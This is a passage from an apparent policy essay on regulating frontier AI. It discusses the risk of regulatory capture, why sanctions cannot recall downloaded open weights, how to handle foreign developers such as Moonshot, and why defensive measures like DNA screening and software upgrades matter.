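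The way a regulator sets standards could also favour the leading firms. Under ARI's blueprint, a developer that demonstrates a stronger precaution can prompt the government to require more of every developer in the next review. This rewards good safety research, but it could also tempt a rich company to promote expensive precautions that its competitors can't afford. ARI leaves the decision to the regulator's independent judgment, and the regulator should ask whether a cheaper precaution would work as well.

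Amodei's proposals raise the suspicion of self-interest because they come from the head of a leading developer and would bind the whole frontier industry. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". This reception doesn't prove the proposals are self-serving, since competitors also have an interest in avoiding regulation. Legislators can test a proposal more directly by working out what it would cost a company just above the threshold.

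### Copied weights and foreign developers

Neither kind of sanction can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. If 20,000 people download a model before the government orders its removal, the order may prevent further downloads, but those people will still have their copies. Officials can fine the developer and bar it from publishing a successor. They can also order cloud companies to stop hosting the model, which makes it less convenient to run at scale, but a criminal with suitable chips could go on using it.

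Open-weight models also limit what officials gain by suspending a closed one. If the best open-weight model is three months behind the best closed one, a six-month suspension of the closed model would keep comparable abilities from the public for only about three months.

The gap may be longer or shorter for a particular danger. AISI's July comparison put leading open models four to seven months behind at hacking. A suspension might also slow the open models if their developers had been training them to imitate the closed model. A three-month gap could still be valuable if defenders used the time to repair software, but a regulator should plan for what happens afterward.

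A second difficulty is that some developers of open-weight models are Chinese, such as Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. American examiners can't station a team at Moonshot or remove its managers, and it may have few assets in the United States from which to collect a fine. The EU requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in Europe, which gives officials someone to contact but not a way to inspect the company's offices.

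Regulators have more influence over businesses that offer foreign models at home. They could require a domestic cloud company to test a Chinese open-weight model, add safeguards or stop hosting it. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to look more closely at companies that host such models. Rules for hosts would not affect people who run the model on their own machines, and strict rules might push some customers to do so.

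Model testing has an advantage here because a government laboratory can download an open-weight model and examine it without the developer's permission. The laboratory can then warn hospitals or power companies about attacks the model makes easier. But the laboratory can't learn from such a test what stronger models Moonshot keeps for itself.

Governments will also have to prepare for dangerous abilities that sanctions can't keep from attackers. The second half of Anthropic's framework proposes measures that work wherever an attacker gets the AI, including screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting disease outbreaks early, and replacing old software in critical infrastructure. Many of these take years to build, while a suspension might gain only a few months.
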